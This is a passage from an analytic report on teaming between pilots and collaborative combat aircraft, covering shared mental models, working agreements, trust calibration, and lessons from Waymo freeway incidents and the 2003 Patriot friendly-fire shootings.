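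The scripted pilot is better evidence that one member can change a team. That pilot's partners were also novices, yet theirs were the only teams whose overall score improved over the first four missions. Some of the advantage came from the experimenter playing the pilot, who flew better than the novices did. But the pilot's method was largely to ask the right person for the right item before the drone arrived, and an engineer could program a machine with a similar routine without solving the whole problem of human intent. Johnson and colleagues later used the pilot's messages this way in a training experiment, and the teams went on to volunteer more information relative to the number of requests.

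The researchers also measured how repetitive each team's messaging was. They recorded which of the three members had written a message in each minute, then looked for repeated sequences. Their measure, determinism, is the share of all recurrences that belong to a repeated sequence. If *P*(*ℓ*) is the frequency of sequences of length *ℓ*, determinism is the sum of *ℓP*(*ℓ*) over sequences of at least a minimum length, divided by the same sum over all lengths. It ranges from 0% for a team that never repeats a sequence to 100% for one that repeats perfectly.

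In three example teams, determinism was 52% with the synthetic pilot, 47% with the scripted one and 34% with a novice. Demir and colleagues conclude that teams do best when their behaviour is somewhere between rigid and erratic. But much of the repetition in the synthetic pilot's team came from minutes in which nobody wrote anything, so the 52% may reflect silence more than a rigid routine.

Merely believing that a teammate is a machine can change how people work. In an earlier experiment with 20 teams, every pilot was human, but the researchers told half of the teams that theirs was synthetic. Those teams liked their pilot more and reported less workload, but they also gave the pilot more suggestions, planned ahead less and handled targets less efficiently. Since no software was limiting these teams, some of the performance loss in human-machine teams may come from the assumptions people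 bring to working with a machine.

Longer experience with a machine made people better at working with it, but no better at noticing when it had misunderstood them. In a third experiment, an experimenter imitated the limited synthetic pilot for 20 teams over ten missions, with a break of a week or two in the middle. The teams came to volunteer more information and ask for less, although the pilot was no more talkative, so a passive machine doesn't inevitably stop its partners from volunteering information. They also got better at working round failures of their displays, but they overcame fewer of the failures in which the pilot misunderstood a message or didn't anticipate a need. Most teams responded poorly in the last mission, when the pilot, supposedly under the control of a hacker, flew to a site known to be dangerous and reported that it was going somewhere else.

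### Shared mental models and results

Psychologists use the term "shared mental model" for the overlap between team members' beliefs about the task, the equipment and each other. Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, divides it into four parts. For a pilot and a CCA, the task part would include what the search is meant to find, and the equipment part would include how far the aircraft's radar reaches. The team part covers who is good at what, and the interaction part covers who does what and when the pilot should step in.

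Teammates' beliefs need to overlap only partly. A navigator has to know that the photographer will need the height before he sets the shutter speed, but she doesn't have to know how to set it herself. A machine's "beliefs" are whatever its software stores and acts on, so one can test the overlap by asking the pilot to predict what the CCA will do next and checking whether the prediction is right.

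Studies of human teams have repeatedly linked overlap in members' knowledge to better performance. Cooke and colleagues' theory of interactive team cognition holds that how members interact as they work matters most. A team can have all the knowledge it needs, properly divided among its members, and still fail because nobody passed it on in time. The two views are compatible up to a point, since people have to know what a teammate needs before they can send it early. But instructors who followed the first view would teach crews more about the machine, while those who followed the second would have crews practise exchanging information.

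The earthquake simulation tested how much mutual understanding helps a person and a robot work together. Each partner began with information that the other lacked. The robot's program included the signs of a coming tremor and the fact that a jammed door takes two to open. The person knew that mud slows movement and that a badly injured victim takes two to carry. About half of the 45 participants had to learn from the robot's behaviour alone. If someone in the other group missed the point of that behaviour, the robot sent an explanation and then an instruction. If these failed, headquarters sent a message asking why the robot might be acting that way. A fixed program simulated the robot's learning, switching to better behaviour once the person gave the right cue, so the study measured only how people learn.

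The messages improved people's understanding. Of those who could receive them, 78% learned to tell when a tremor was coming, against 36% of the others. Everyone in the group with messages could say where the robot would shelter, compared with just over half of the other group. The group with messages also found the work more demanding, rating it 9.7 on average on a 20-point scale, against 6.6, and did not trust the robot any more than the other group did.

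Performance improved on only one measure. Tremors caught the better-informed group in the open less often, with an average of 8.5 hits against 11.1. That group also stepped in mud less, but by too little to rule out chance. An earlier study from 2022, with a similar design, found better understanding but no gain in performance.

Understanding may still be useful. Every team rescued every victim, so the number of rescues couldn't have revealed a benefit. The one measure that did improve was closely tied to what the messages had taught, since a person who recognises the warning and knows where to stand will be hit less. Van den Bosch and colleagues also suggest that the extra mental effort may improve performance only after longer practice. CCA crews should therefore be tested separately on understanding and performance, because a pilot may be able to describe the aircraft's logic perfectly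 and still fly no better with it if the mission doesn't depend on the part she has learned.

### Keeping shared understanding current

One way to help machines understand their partners better is to record what people think while they work together. In *Humans' ALMANAC*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) had 25 pairs of people reproduce a route on a map. One partner could see the route and described it by text to the other, who drew it. Participants briefly explained themselves at three points during the task. Afterwards they labelled each of their actions with their reason for it, what they thought their partner intended and how clear the shared goal was. This produced 2,987 labelled actions.

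In 13 of the pairs, the person giving directions could watch the drawing as it took shape. In the larger portion of the data, people in these pairs judged that their partner had understood them in about 66% of actions, compared with 49% for pairs without the view. The smaller portion showed a gap in the same direction. Pairs varied so much that this is only a hint, but it agrees with what happened to the separated airline crews. The researchers also gave the records to six language models. The labels helped in predicting what people would do next, but the models had limited success in inferring the reasoning behind an action. The task was slow and involved only people, so it differs considerably from a pilot working with a CCA in combat.

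A record can also go out of date. Lindley and colleagues, at Microsoft Research, studied two teams and their own experience of working with AI agents that draw on shared files of goals and plans. They describe a cycle in which collaborators build a shared understanding, act on it, lose it as circumstances change, and have to rebuild it. The files remain throughout, so an agent may keep following a plan that no longer serves a purpose. Adding more files may not help, as they cite another 2026 study in which giving agents files of background information raised computing costs without generally improving their success. Their own account is based on office and scientific work, and nobody has yet tested its predictions.

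The "screen north" example has the same weakness. Even if the software has stored the first pilot's purpose, the enemy she was worried about may already have come through. The CCA will then keep searching the north for a reason that no longer applies. It could sensibly prompt the pilot to confirm the search after a change of pilot, a new objective or the loss of a contact. Each prompt takes up attention, which Cropsey says pilots are short of, so crews and engineers will have to decide in advance which changes justify a prompt.

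## Shared norms of behaviour between people and autonomous systems

A behavioural norm is a rule of conduct that team members follow and expect the others to follow. For example, a crew and its engineers might agree that a CCA will ask for confirmation after every change of pilot. The new pilot then knows to expect the question, and the CCA's software can wait for the answer. Norms save a crew a lot of talking, because a pilot who already knows what the others will do doesn't have to ask.

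### Norms, commands, limits and habits

A mission plan that reserves the air between 24,000 and 26,000 feet for a CCA sets a norm. The CCA has to stay in that block, everyone else has to stay out, and each side plans on the other doing so. Norms differ from commands, safety limits and habits. A pilot who tells the CCA to climb to 25,000 feet is giving a command, which applies to one aircraft on one occasion. Engineers who program the aircraft never to fly below 1,000 feet are setting a safety limit, which works whether or not anyone else knows about it. If the aircraft usually cruises at 27,000 feet because it burns less fuel there, that is a habit, and nobody has grounds for complaint when it cruises lower.

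Pilots can come to treat an autonomous system's habit as a norm without noticing. After watching a CCA turn left at the end of each of forty search legs, a pilot may start flying close on its right, although no rule requires it to turn left. If her safety depends on the left turn, she should ask the engineers to make it a rule. Otherwise they may change the behaviour without knowing that anyone relied on it.

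### What airlines taught their crews

Airlines had to work out norms for human crews first. In December 1978, the crew of United Airlines Flight 173 circled near Portland, Oregon, working on a landing-gear problem until the aircraft ran out of fuel. The flight engineer had mentioned the fuel, but nobody got the captain to act on it in time. Shively, Lachter and colleagues list this among the accidents that exposed a need for training in leadership and decision-making in *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*. In the 1980s, industry and government developed crew resource management, which trains a crew to use all the information, equipment and people it has.

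Under its norms, a junior pilot with important information offers it unasked, and tries another way if the captain doesn't take it in. The captain has to listen but makes the final decision. Crews also cross-check each other using a routine called verbalize, verify, monitor. A pilot taxiing at an unfamiliar airport announces a right turn before making it, the other pilot checks that against the cleared route and answers, and both watch the turn. Checklists similarly use challenge and response, in which one pilot reads an item and the other checks the switch and replies with its setting.

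Crew members are more willing to correct each other if they expect mistakes. Admitting an error hurt older generations of pilots professionally and socially, so they tended to play errors down. Current training treats individual errors as inevitable and makes the crew responsible for catching them.

Early courses borrowed from business-school management training and assessed pilots' personalities and leadership styles. Pilots disliked them, and airlines found it hard to tell whether the courses changed anything in the cockpit. Instructors now teach and grade observable behaviour. This makes the norms easier to extend to a machine, because an observer can check whether a CCA announced a descent before starting it, even though nobody can assess its attitude.

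Some of the norms need rethinking for machines. Fear of the captain can keep a co-pilot quiet but not a machine, so Shively and colleagues see getting the person to listen as the harder problem. A co-pilot can touch a distracted captain on the shoulder, but a machine needs another way to get the captain's attention. It also needs a threshold for making suggestions, since pilots would soon ignore a planner that proposed a new route whenever the wind shifted slightly. The crew could set a minimum saving in risk or cost for a suggestion, or let the planner make small changes without approval.

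### Flight lead and wingman

Fighter pilots have less time to talk, so they settle more in advance. They often call their standing agreements "contracts", and squadrons write many of them down as standards so that the flight lead only has to brief the exceptions. A pilot who loses sight of a partner's aircraft says "blind" at once, and the partner helps the pilot find it or the two separate by altitude. The lead also sets a fuel level at which everyone must head home, so a wingman who reports reaching it isn't asking for permission. In a practice fight, a pilot of any rank can call "knock it off", and everyone stops manoeuvring against each other.

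Penney (2022), a former F-16 pilot, argued in *Five Imperatives for Developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Teaming Operations* that engineers should model the teamwork of a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) on human formations, and do so from the start because teamwork interacts with all the rest of its software. She wanted CCAs to share critical information, keep the same tactical priorities as their pilots and defer to human control. She also called for plans for when communications are lost.

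Penney later chaired the February 2026 panel on CCAs, where Epperson warned against copying human formations too closely. According to the Air & Space Forces Association's transcript, he said people had first imagined a normal formation with one crewed fighter and perhaps three CCAs as wingmen. He expects a more fluid arrangement and doesn't want test units to assume a CCA is just another fighter. The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The contract on fuel would work in almost any formation. But "blind" assumes a pilot looking out of a cockpit, so engineers would have to redefine it for an aircraft that follows its partners by datalink and sensors.

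### Working agreements

A working agreement is a norm, fixed in advance, for who does which task, when control passes, and when a person may override the system. Shively and colleagues count it among the design patterns of human-autonomy teaming, which are general solutions to recurring problems that engineers adapt to each case. Neighbouring air traffic control centres already sign similar letters of agreement, which fix, for example, the altitude at which one centre passes aircraft to the other, so that controllers don't have to negotiate each flight.

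The division of tasks can be conditional. A machine might follow a route on its own authority until it detects a possible hazard, then ask the operator whether to continue. Transfers of control are harder to get right. Software could take over some of a pilot's tasks when it detects that she is overloaded. She has to know that it has done so, but an alert would distract her when she is already struggling to keep up. Shively and colleagues suggest letting the operator start the transfer herself, by voice or with a button, so that she controls the timing.

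The same paper also considers letting automation overrule a person, the reverse of the usual override. If an airline pilot strays far from the flight plan without a plausible explanation, the automation might have authority to contact air traffic control or, in an extreme case, take over the aircraft. An airline that wanted this would have to define "plausible explanation" in terms the software could apply.

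*Pluggable Social Artificial Intelligence for Enabling Human-Agent Teaming* (van Diggelen, Barnhoorn and colleagues, 2018), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, puts agreements into a form that software can process. Each agreement is an obligation or a prohibition that applies to a particular agent in a particular context. For example, a ground robot may be obliged to tell its human partner when it detects a possibly hostile target, and a drone may be prohibited from flying over a village. Either party can propose an agreement, which the other accepts or rejects, and they can cancel it later. The researchers built a prototype with a simulated swarm of surveillance drones, which shows that the scheme can run but not that crews do better with it.

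How much people delegate can also vary. In *Designing by Degree*, van Tuijn and colleagues developed three patterns for an uncrewed naval vessel and evaluated them with domain experts. In one, the crew delegates tasks, in another it delegates goals, and the third mixes levels of automation across the stages of a decision. For example, "search this square" is a task, and "make sure no submarine gets past" is a goal. A goal leaves the vessel more to decide, so the crew needs more agreements about what the vessel may do to achieve it.

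### A sample agreement for "screen north"

The following agreement is an invented example for one CCA on the "screen north" search described earlier. A real crew would choose its own numbers.

| Situation | What the CCA does | What the pilots do |
|---|---|---|
| Normal search | Chooses its own path between 24,000 and 26,000 feet and reports every new contact | The pilot in control decides how to respond to contacts and tells the CCA if her plan changes |
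| Change of pilot | Continues the search and sends the new pilot its purpose, the area covered and the fuel remaining | The first pilot stays in charge until the second says he has control |
| Loss of datalink | Searches for one more minute, then circles at a set point inside its block. After ten minutes, flies home by a set route. Releases no weapons | Treat the rest of the northern sky as unsearched, and keep clear of the circling point and the route |
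| Ambiguous order | Continues the search and asks one question offering two choices. If no answer comes in ten seconds, keeps searching | The pilot in control picks one, or repeats the order in standard words |
| Abort | Stops the search at once, asks nothing, makes its weapons safe and goes to the circling point | Any pilot in the formation may call it, but only the pilot in control may start a new play |

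Loss of datalink needs the most detail because nobody can clear up a misunderstanding once the link is down. Van Diggelen and colleagues make the same point about robots hunting sea mines, which can communicate very little underwater and may have to solve unexpected problems alone. The start of the one-minute wait also needs a definition. If the CCA still receives the pilot's messages but she no longer receives its reports, she knows that the link is broken but the CCA does not. Her tablet should therefore acknowledge each report, and the CCA should start the wait when the acknowledgements stop.

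The order "come back" is ambiguous because it could mean rejoining the formation or flying home. Sometimes the order is clear but the machine has information that the pilot lacks. The TNO researchers give the example of a drone ordered back to the command post by its operator. If its battery is too low, it should report that rather than try and fail. If the flight would expose it to enemy fire, it should propose an alternative. If it is about to photograph something under an earlier order, it needs to ask which order comes first. A fighter pilot has little time for such exchanges, so the sample agreement allows one question and specifies what happens if she doesn't answer.

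No one may question an abort call, because the pilot who makes it may have seen a collision coming. Letting everyone call an abort follows the practice for "knock it off" but is risky in combat, where a mistaken or forged call could remove the screen that the formation depends on. Some crews might therefore reserve the abort for the pilot in control. The command can't reach an aircraft whose datalink has failed, so the agreement forbids weapon release from the moment the link is lost.

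### Where norms come from

Designers write some norms into the software before any crew sees it. Every aircraft with that software then behaves the same way, which is a great help to crews who haven't flown with them before. But designers can't foresee every mission, and the Air Force buys mission autonomy software from more than one firm. If one firm's collaborative combat aircraft circles when it loses its link and another's flies straight home, a pilot has to remember which one she is flying with.

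Crews can settle other norms in mission planning. Jensen told the February panel that planners have to give the CCA a set of requirements and constraints for working with the rest of the force, and that the mission will fail if they can't. But the crew can negotiate only what the software can represent. Two human pilots can agree to be more cautious if the weather "looks bad", but a CCA needs a figure for visibility or cloud height. A flight plan is already digital and easy to transfer, but Shively and colleagues think the other parts of a briefing may need their own interface. Agreements made in planning also tend to stay with the people who made them, so a pilot from another base who takes control halfway through the mission won't know about a rule unless someone has passed it on.

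People pick up the remaining norms from each other's conduct. The synthetic pilot's partners volunteered less information as they adopted its way of communicating. In a later training study, a machine that communicated better improved human communication. A CCA won't learn its pilot's habits unless engineers have built it to, so the pilot will do most of the adapting. She may adapt without noticing, and she can't brief another pilot on a rule she has never put into words.

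Designers should therefore set the rules that strangers depend on, such as what a CCA does when it loses its datalink, and these rules should be the same for every firm. Planners can set the rules that vary with the mission. Conduct is a good enough guide to matters of style, such as how much detail a pilot likes in a report, because a wrong guess wastes only a few seconds.

### Following a norm or satisfying a constraint

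One objection is that a CCA can't share norms with anyone. A pilot who stays in her block knows that others are relying on her. If she drifts out, she recognises that she has broken a rule, warns them and goes back. The CCA's software just rejects flight paths that leave the block. On this view, only the pilot is following a norm, because the CCA is merely satisfying a constraint.

For most of a flight, the other pilots only need the CCA to stay between 24,000 and 26,000 feet, and software may hold those limits more reliably than a tired human pilot during combat. The TNO scheme explicitly treats its agreements as constraints on what an agent may do.

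The distinction matters when the constraint fails or doesn't fit the situation. In the simulator study of armed ships described earlier, the automated pilot sometimes found no manoeuvre that satisfied its avoidance rule, and it flew on into range without a warning. A human pilot would probably have shouted one. Engineers can program the warning as a second obligation that applies when the aircraft is about to break the first. They can also program a call to the other aircraft and a return to the block. A machine that did all of this would give its crew most of the practical benefits of a teammate who understands the rule, whether or not the machine understands it.

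Engineers will find it much harder to cover situations nobody has anticipated. A person who knows what a rule is for can extend it to a new case, and can often tell which of two conflicting rules should give way. Software can do this only as well as its design or training allows.

### An altitude block among 150 aircraft

In Jensen's strike package of 150 aircraft, most pilots will never have trained with a CCA and few will know whose software it carries. An altitude block suits them because it requires them to know so little. The rule is the same for people and machines, it takes one line in a briefing, and anyone who has the aircraft on a display can see whether it is following the rule. Epperson expects planners to pass such information to CCAs much as they already pass it to crewed flights at different bases.

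The hard cases are those in which the CCA has a good reason to leave its block. Jensen worried about the flight home, when a CCA might pass through someone else's block. A human pilot would announce the descent on the radio and wait for a gap. The CCA or the person controlling it has to make the same call, in words that every pilot understands. If control has just passed from one pilot to another, each may assume that the other has made the call. The CCA may also meet an aircraft that has strayed into its block. If the only way to avoid a collision is to climb out, it should climb, so the agreement has to rank avoiding a collision above staying in the block and require a warning to whoever is above.

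The standard also has to rise with the number of CCAs. If each has a 1% chance of leaving its block without warning on a given mission, and failures are independent, the chance that at least one does so is about 4% with four in the package and about 40% with 50 (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). The failures may well not be independent, since aircraft running the same software could all make the same mistake in the same conditions, and pilots who had planned for one stray aircraft might then meet a dozen.

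### Waymo on the freeway

Driverless cars have made the same mistake in groups. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a lane closure and into freeway lanes under construction, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. In April, Waymo cars in Phoenix had driven past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones, once on the 11th and five times on the 19th. Waymo changed the software in June, but on 5 November three of its cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

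The workers behind the cones are in the same position as the pilots around an altitude block. They have never trained with the cars and rely on a simple rule that every driver is supposed to know. Cones are spaced widely enough to drive between, so they keep traffic out only if drivers treat the line as closed. The recall report attributes the May entries to the software giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. Only the first fault involves ranking the rule too low, because a car that doesn't recognise the zone can't apply the rule at all.

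On 6 November, highway patrol officers on Interstate 280 in San Francisco were running a traffic break, in which they slow and hold traffic behind their cars while someone clears a hazard, in this case debris. No cones or signs marked the norm of staying behind the patrol cars. Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, describes a driverless Waymo edging towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitating. An officer swerved into the gap, and the Waymo moved back into line. The gap had been physically clear, but a human driver would usually have understood that the police were holding everyone back for a reason, even without knowing what it was.

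Waymo and the highway patrol had jointly developed protocols for freeway driving, according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*, but these didn't stop the car from trying to pass. The patrol said it had no contact with the company about the incident before or afterwards, so the officers had to improvise.

In April, California also approved regulations for such cases. Companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Officials can send a company an electronic boundary and require its cars to leave or avoid the area within two minutes. That is useful at a fire that burns for hours but too slow for a traffic break, because a car at 60 miles an hour covers two miles in two minutes, and officers need it to respond to the patrol cars in front of it.

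On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and the company then suspended driverless freeway rides elsewhere too. According to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lifts the ban. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", said nobody was hurt on Route 101, and says its cars have reduced injury-causing crashes by 82%. Cars with a good average safety record can still have a serious fault in one situation, and fewer crashes elsewhere don't protect road workers if the cars fail to respect a lane closure.

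Waymo could give its cars a default for situations that no specific rule covers. If police or workers are holding other traffic and the car can't determine why, it would stay behind them and contact a remote operator. A CCA could similarly hold inside its block and query its pilot when the aircraft around it break off for no reason it can identify. Waiting can be dangerous, because other drivers can hit a car stopped on a freeway and an aircraft circling in one place is an easy target, so the agreement also has to set how long the machine waits and what it does next.

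## Trust that matches what the system can do

A working agreement may require a CCA to stay between 24,000 and 26,000 feet, but a pilot at 27,000 feet still has to decide how closely to watch it. Her decision depends partly on how much she trusts it. In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent (a person or a machine) will help an individual achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The pilot is vulnerable because the CCA could climb and hit her aircraft.

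Trust is an attitude and differs from reliance, which is a behaviour. A pilot may trust a CCA to search a sector but search it herself because giving the order would take longer. She may also doubt its report and act on it anyway because she is too busy to check. An observer therefore can't tell how much she trusts the aircraft just by watching her use it.

Trust is calibrated when a person's reliance matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. With overtrust, she relies on it more than its performance justifies, and with undertrust, less. Both cause losses, as in this example of a CCA that identifies other aircraft:

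| | The CCA identifies aircraft well here | The CCA identifies aircraft badly here |
|---|---|---|
| **The pilot relies on it** | Calibrated: she saves time for her own flying | Overtrust: she attacks the wrong aircraft or ignores a real threat |
| **The pilot doesn't rely on it** | Undertrust: she repeats work the CCA has done correctly and falls behind | Calibrated: she identifies the aircraft herself |

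Lee and See give examples of overtrust and undertrust. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* didn't step in when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit. Undertrust is easier to miss because it seldom causes an accident that would be investigated.

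### Why an average misleads

Suppose a CCA identifies aircraft correctly 95% of the time in clear conditions and 60% of the time when an enemy is jamming its radar. If 80 of every 100 identifications are made in clear conditions and the rest under jamming, its average reliability is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%. A pilot who knows only the average will trust the CCA slightly too little in clear conditions and far too much under jamming.

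Suppose also that she can check any identification in 10 seconds, and that acting on a wrong one wastes 50 seconds. On average, checking saves time if the chance of an error multiplied by 50 seconds is more than 10 seconds, so it is worthwhile only when reliability is below 80%. The average reliability is 88%, so a pilot who goes by the average will check nothing.

| Over 100 identifications | Checks | Errors accepted | Time lost |
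|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the average, so accepts everything | 0 | 12 | 600 seconds |
| Checks everything | 100 | 0 | 1,000 seconds |
| Checks only under jamming | 20 | 4 | 400 seconds |

If the enemy starts jamming half the time, the CCA's average reliability falls to 77.5%, and the pilot who goes by that average will check every identification, including those made in clear conditions, which are 95% reliable. She now trusts the CCA too little in clear conditions, whereas before she trusted it too much under jamming, even though its reliability in each condition hasn't changed.

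The stakes matter too. If a wrong identification could lead her to shoot down a friendly aircraft, she should check in clear conditions as well, because saving ten seconds isn't worth a 5% chance of that.

Lee and See use "resolution" for how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. The pilot who goes by the average has an accurate figure, but her trust has no resolution. Lee and See also say that trust varies in how specific it is to one function of a system. A pilot might reasonably trust a CCA to hold its altitude and distrust its identifications. She may also need different levels of trust for different firms' mission autonomy, since Jensen says the packages aren't equally capable. She can adjust her trust for jamming only if she knows it is happening, so the CCA has to report it.

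### How trust grows, falls and recovers

Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) describe accounts in which trust develops in stages. A person first forms an accurate mental model of the system, which lets her predict what it will do. Her trust then depends on whether the system does its tasks correctly. Epperson told the February panel that trust comes from "sets and reps" rather than from any single event.

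As a rule of thumb, if a system has worked *n* times without failing, its failure rate is probably below about 3/*n*, because a system with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of such a run. Thirty successful searches therefore rule out only failure rates above about 10%, and it takes 300 to rule out rates above 1%. The rule applies only to conditions like those of the searches, so 300 successes in clear air don't show how often the system will fail under jamming.

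Pilots also form opinions from other people's experience. Lee and See include reputation and gossip among the influences on trust, so a story about one CCA straying from its block could make pilots suspicious of all CCAs, even if they have never flown with one.

A failure usually lowers trust more than a success raises it. Whether a large drop is justified depends on why the system failed. If a CCA fails once in 300 searches for a reason unlikely to recur, its pilot has little reason to change how she uses it. If it failed because of jamming, she should stop relying on it under jamming and otherwise use it as before. If nobody can explain the failure, she may lose confidence in everything the aircraft does and start directing each turn herself, which adds to her workload.

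Repairing trust therefore takes both an explanation and new evidence. An explanation can restore her reliance on the CCA in conditions the fault didn't affect, but she needs to see it succeed repeatedly in the conditions where it failed. Reassurance from the manufacturer isn't evidence that the aircraft has improved. If engineers have changed the software, part of the aircraft's earlier record may no longer apply.

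Organisations can also misjudge how much to trust a system. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, worries that the service will use early setbacks in exercises as an excuse to "retreat" from CCAs, according to Defense News' *Trust between operators CCAs starts with simulations former Air Force secretary* (2026). That would be undertrust by a whole service. A service committed to a delivery date could also overtrust a system by declaring a fault fixed too soon.

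### Pilots who asked to see less

The pilots Helfrich described wanted every detail at first, but they came to rely on the CCA more and later directed it with short plays. Helfrich attributed the change to trust built over hundreds of simulated runs. He said it happened especially on "more high gain" tasks, a pilots' term for work that needs close and constant control.

That last detail allows a different explanation. A pilot who is busy with a demanding task may ask for less information because she has no attention left for it, regardless of how much she trusts the aircraft. Cropsey's warning about pilots drowning in data suggests that this pressure is real. The pilot may also have stopped looking because nothing has gone wrong so far, which would make her comfortable without showing that her trust matches what the aircraft can do.

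Pilots with calibrated trust would know when to look again, and testers could check for this by jamming a simulated CCA without warning. Pilots who bring the hidden details back and start checking have learned where the aircraft is weak, while those who carry on as before have probably only grown used to it. The test would work best with pilots who had already seen some failures, because nobody can learn a system's error boundary from hundreds of successes. Helfrich didn't mention any failures in the earlier runs.

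His account is therefore good evidence that reliance grew, but weak evidence that it grew by the right amount. Better evidence would require measuring trust during the task. Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023) argue in *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* that avoiding both distrust and overtrust requires assessing trust in real time. One aim of the training that Johnson and colleagues tested was to match reliance to dependability.

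### From the simulator to the air

Penney asked the officers on the February panel whether the trust pilots had developed in simulation would carry over to flight, since the physical world often differs from models of it. Helfrich answered that both firms' mission autonomy had flown as expected and as it had in simulation, although the team was still learning to account for wind and wind shear (a sudden change in wind over a short distance). He also said the F-22's control interface had worked in the air as it had on the ground. Jensen agreed that trust comes from repeatedly seeing the system do what one expects.

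These results were encouraging but few. By Helfrich's account, the General Atomics jet had flown with its mission autonomy only a couple of weeks earlier, and Anduril's had done so the day before. The F-22 had controlled a stand-in drone, not a CCA. The flights were a reasonable test of whether the simulator represented basic flying correctly, but they couldn't show that the software would make good tactical choices against an enemy trying to confuse it.

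In July, Kendall called simulation with people in the cockpits the best tool for learning to use CCAs effectively, because crews can complete more trials. This fits the rule of thumb above, since a crew that flies ten simulated fights a day can complete 300 in a month, while the same number of real flights could take years. In December, Trevithick reported, Cropsey said that simulation also lets crews make their errors before anyone risks a life.

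Kendall also said that in simulated battles the side with CCAs was beating the side without them and losing no crewed fighters. Such results are only as sound as the simulator's assumptions. If its designers set the CCAs' reliability under jamming at 95% when the real figure is 60%, more trials will only make pilots more confident that it is 95%.

Some of what pilots learn in a simulator should carry over well to real flight. The tablet has the same buttons, and if the simulator runs the real mission autonomy, the software will make the same choice from the same inputs. But a real radar picks up clutter and interference that a simulated one may leave out, so the software may behave differently in flight. The pilot may also behave differently. Lee and See's definition of trust requires vulnerability, and a pilot in a simulator can't be hurt, so she may repeatedly let a simulated CCA cross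 close in front of her and still turn away from a real one.

Aircraft that carry both a pilot and the autonomy can close part of this gap. Epperson named two such efforts. The X-62A, or VISTA, is a modified F-16 that can fly under experimental software with people aboard. VENOM is a project to fit F-16s with autonomy in a similar way, and Epperson mentioned it only as a future possibility. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) reports that Kendall rode in an AI-controlled F-16 in May 2024 as it pursued a crewed jet at more than 550 miles an hour. He later described how testers collected data in flight, ran a million simulations to adjust the software overnight, and flew again the next day.

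This method uses real flights to correct the simulator as well as the software, so pilots have more reason to trust later simulations. A pilot aboard can also feel each manoeuvre and take over if she dislikes it, but a pilot directing a CCA from another cockpit can do neither. Riding in an X-62A could teach her that software can fly a fighter well, but she would still have to learn how far to trust a CCA she can observe only through a datalink.

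Emerald Flag in December should add the first evidence from a large live exercise, but a few flights won't be enough to measure how pilots' trust changes over time. According to slides on the National Academies website, researchers interviewed and surveyed about 500 F-16 pilots from 2015 to 2018 about the system that automatically pulls the jet up when it is about to hit the ground. The Air Force could follow CCA pilots in the same way as they move from simulators to ordinary squadrons.

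### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The US Army's Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, shows what can go wrong when crews learn to trust automation under one set of conditions and then fight under another. In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. The system had classified one aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars and the other as a ballistic missile. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reported a third incident, in which a Patriot mistakenly tracked another US fighter and the pilot bombed the Patriot's radar.

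The Patriot performed very well at its main job. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, found that Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success.

But the coalition also flew about 41,000 aircraft sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile. The Patriots shot down an aircraft on only about one friendly sortie in 20,000, but the U.S. Army Research Laboratory calculated that 18% of Patriot engagements were fratricides, or attacks on their own side. That corresponds to two of 11 engagements. An operator about to fire needed to know this second rate, the share of targets that were friendly, rather than the risk to each passing aircraft.

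The Defense Science Board described the operating protocol as largely automatic and said the Army had trained operators to trust the software. Both make sense under a heavy missile attack, when a delay could let a missile through. But the crews had also lost some of the skills they needed to question the system. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reports that, in a briefing that year, the Army acknowledged it had for 12 years trained the officers who control Patriot fire to focus mainly on ballistic missiles. It also acknowledged that some of their skills in keeping track of all the aircraft around them had "atrophied". Hayhurst, Covas-Smith and Harris write in *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen* (2025) that excess trust turned a human-supervised system into a fully autonomous weapon in practice.

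Overtrust was one cause among several. The radio system used to identify friendly aircraft performed very badly in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises. Batteries had poor links to other air defences and sometimes to their own headquarters. An operator who doubted a classification might have had little to check it against and only seconds to decide. The Defense Science Board cautioned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes, and CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, attributed the shootings to a complex mix of human and machine failures.

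The Board recommended giving operators more control, with changes to software, displays and training to support it. *Not by widgets alone*, in Armed Forces Journal, reported that the Army Research Laboratory's team had also recommended effective operator control and a fresh look at how much expertise crews need. Control and expertise depend on each other, because an operator trained to accept the machine's classification will probably accept it even if he has a button to reject it. More control also has a drawback, since the same automatic protocol had helped to stop the missiles.

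CCA crews could develop the same habit in simulators. If nearly every contact in a simulated battle is an enemy, a pilot will learn that she can usually believe a CCA when it reports an enemy. On a real mission with thousands of friendly flights, the same software could produce mostly false alarms. Instructors can prepare her by filling some simulated missions with friendly and civilian aircraft and making the CCA misidentify a few of them.

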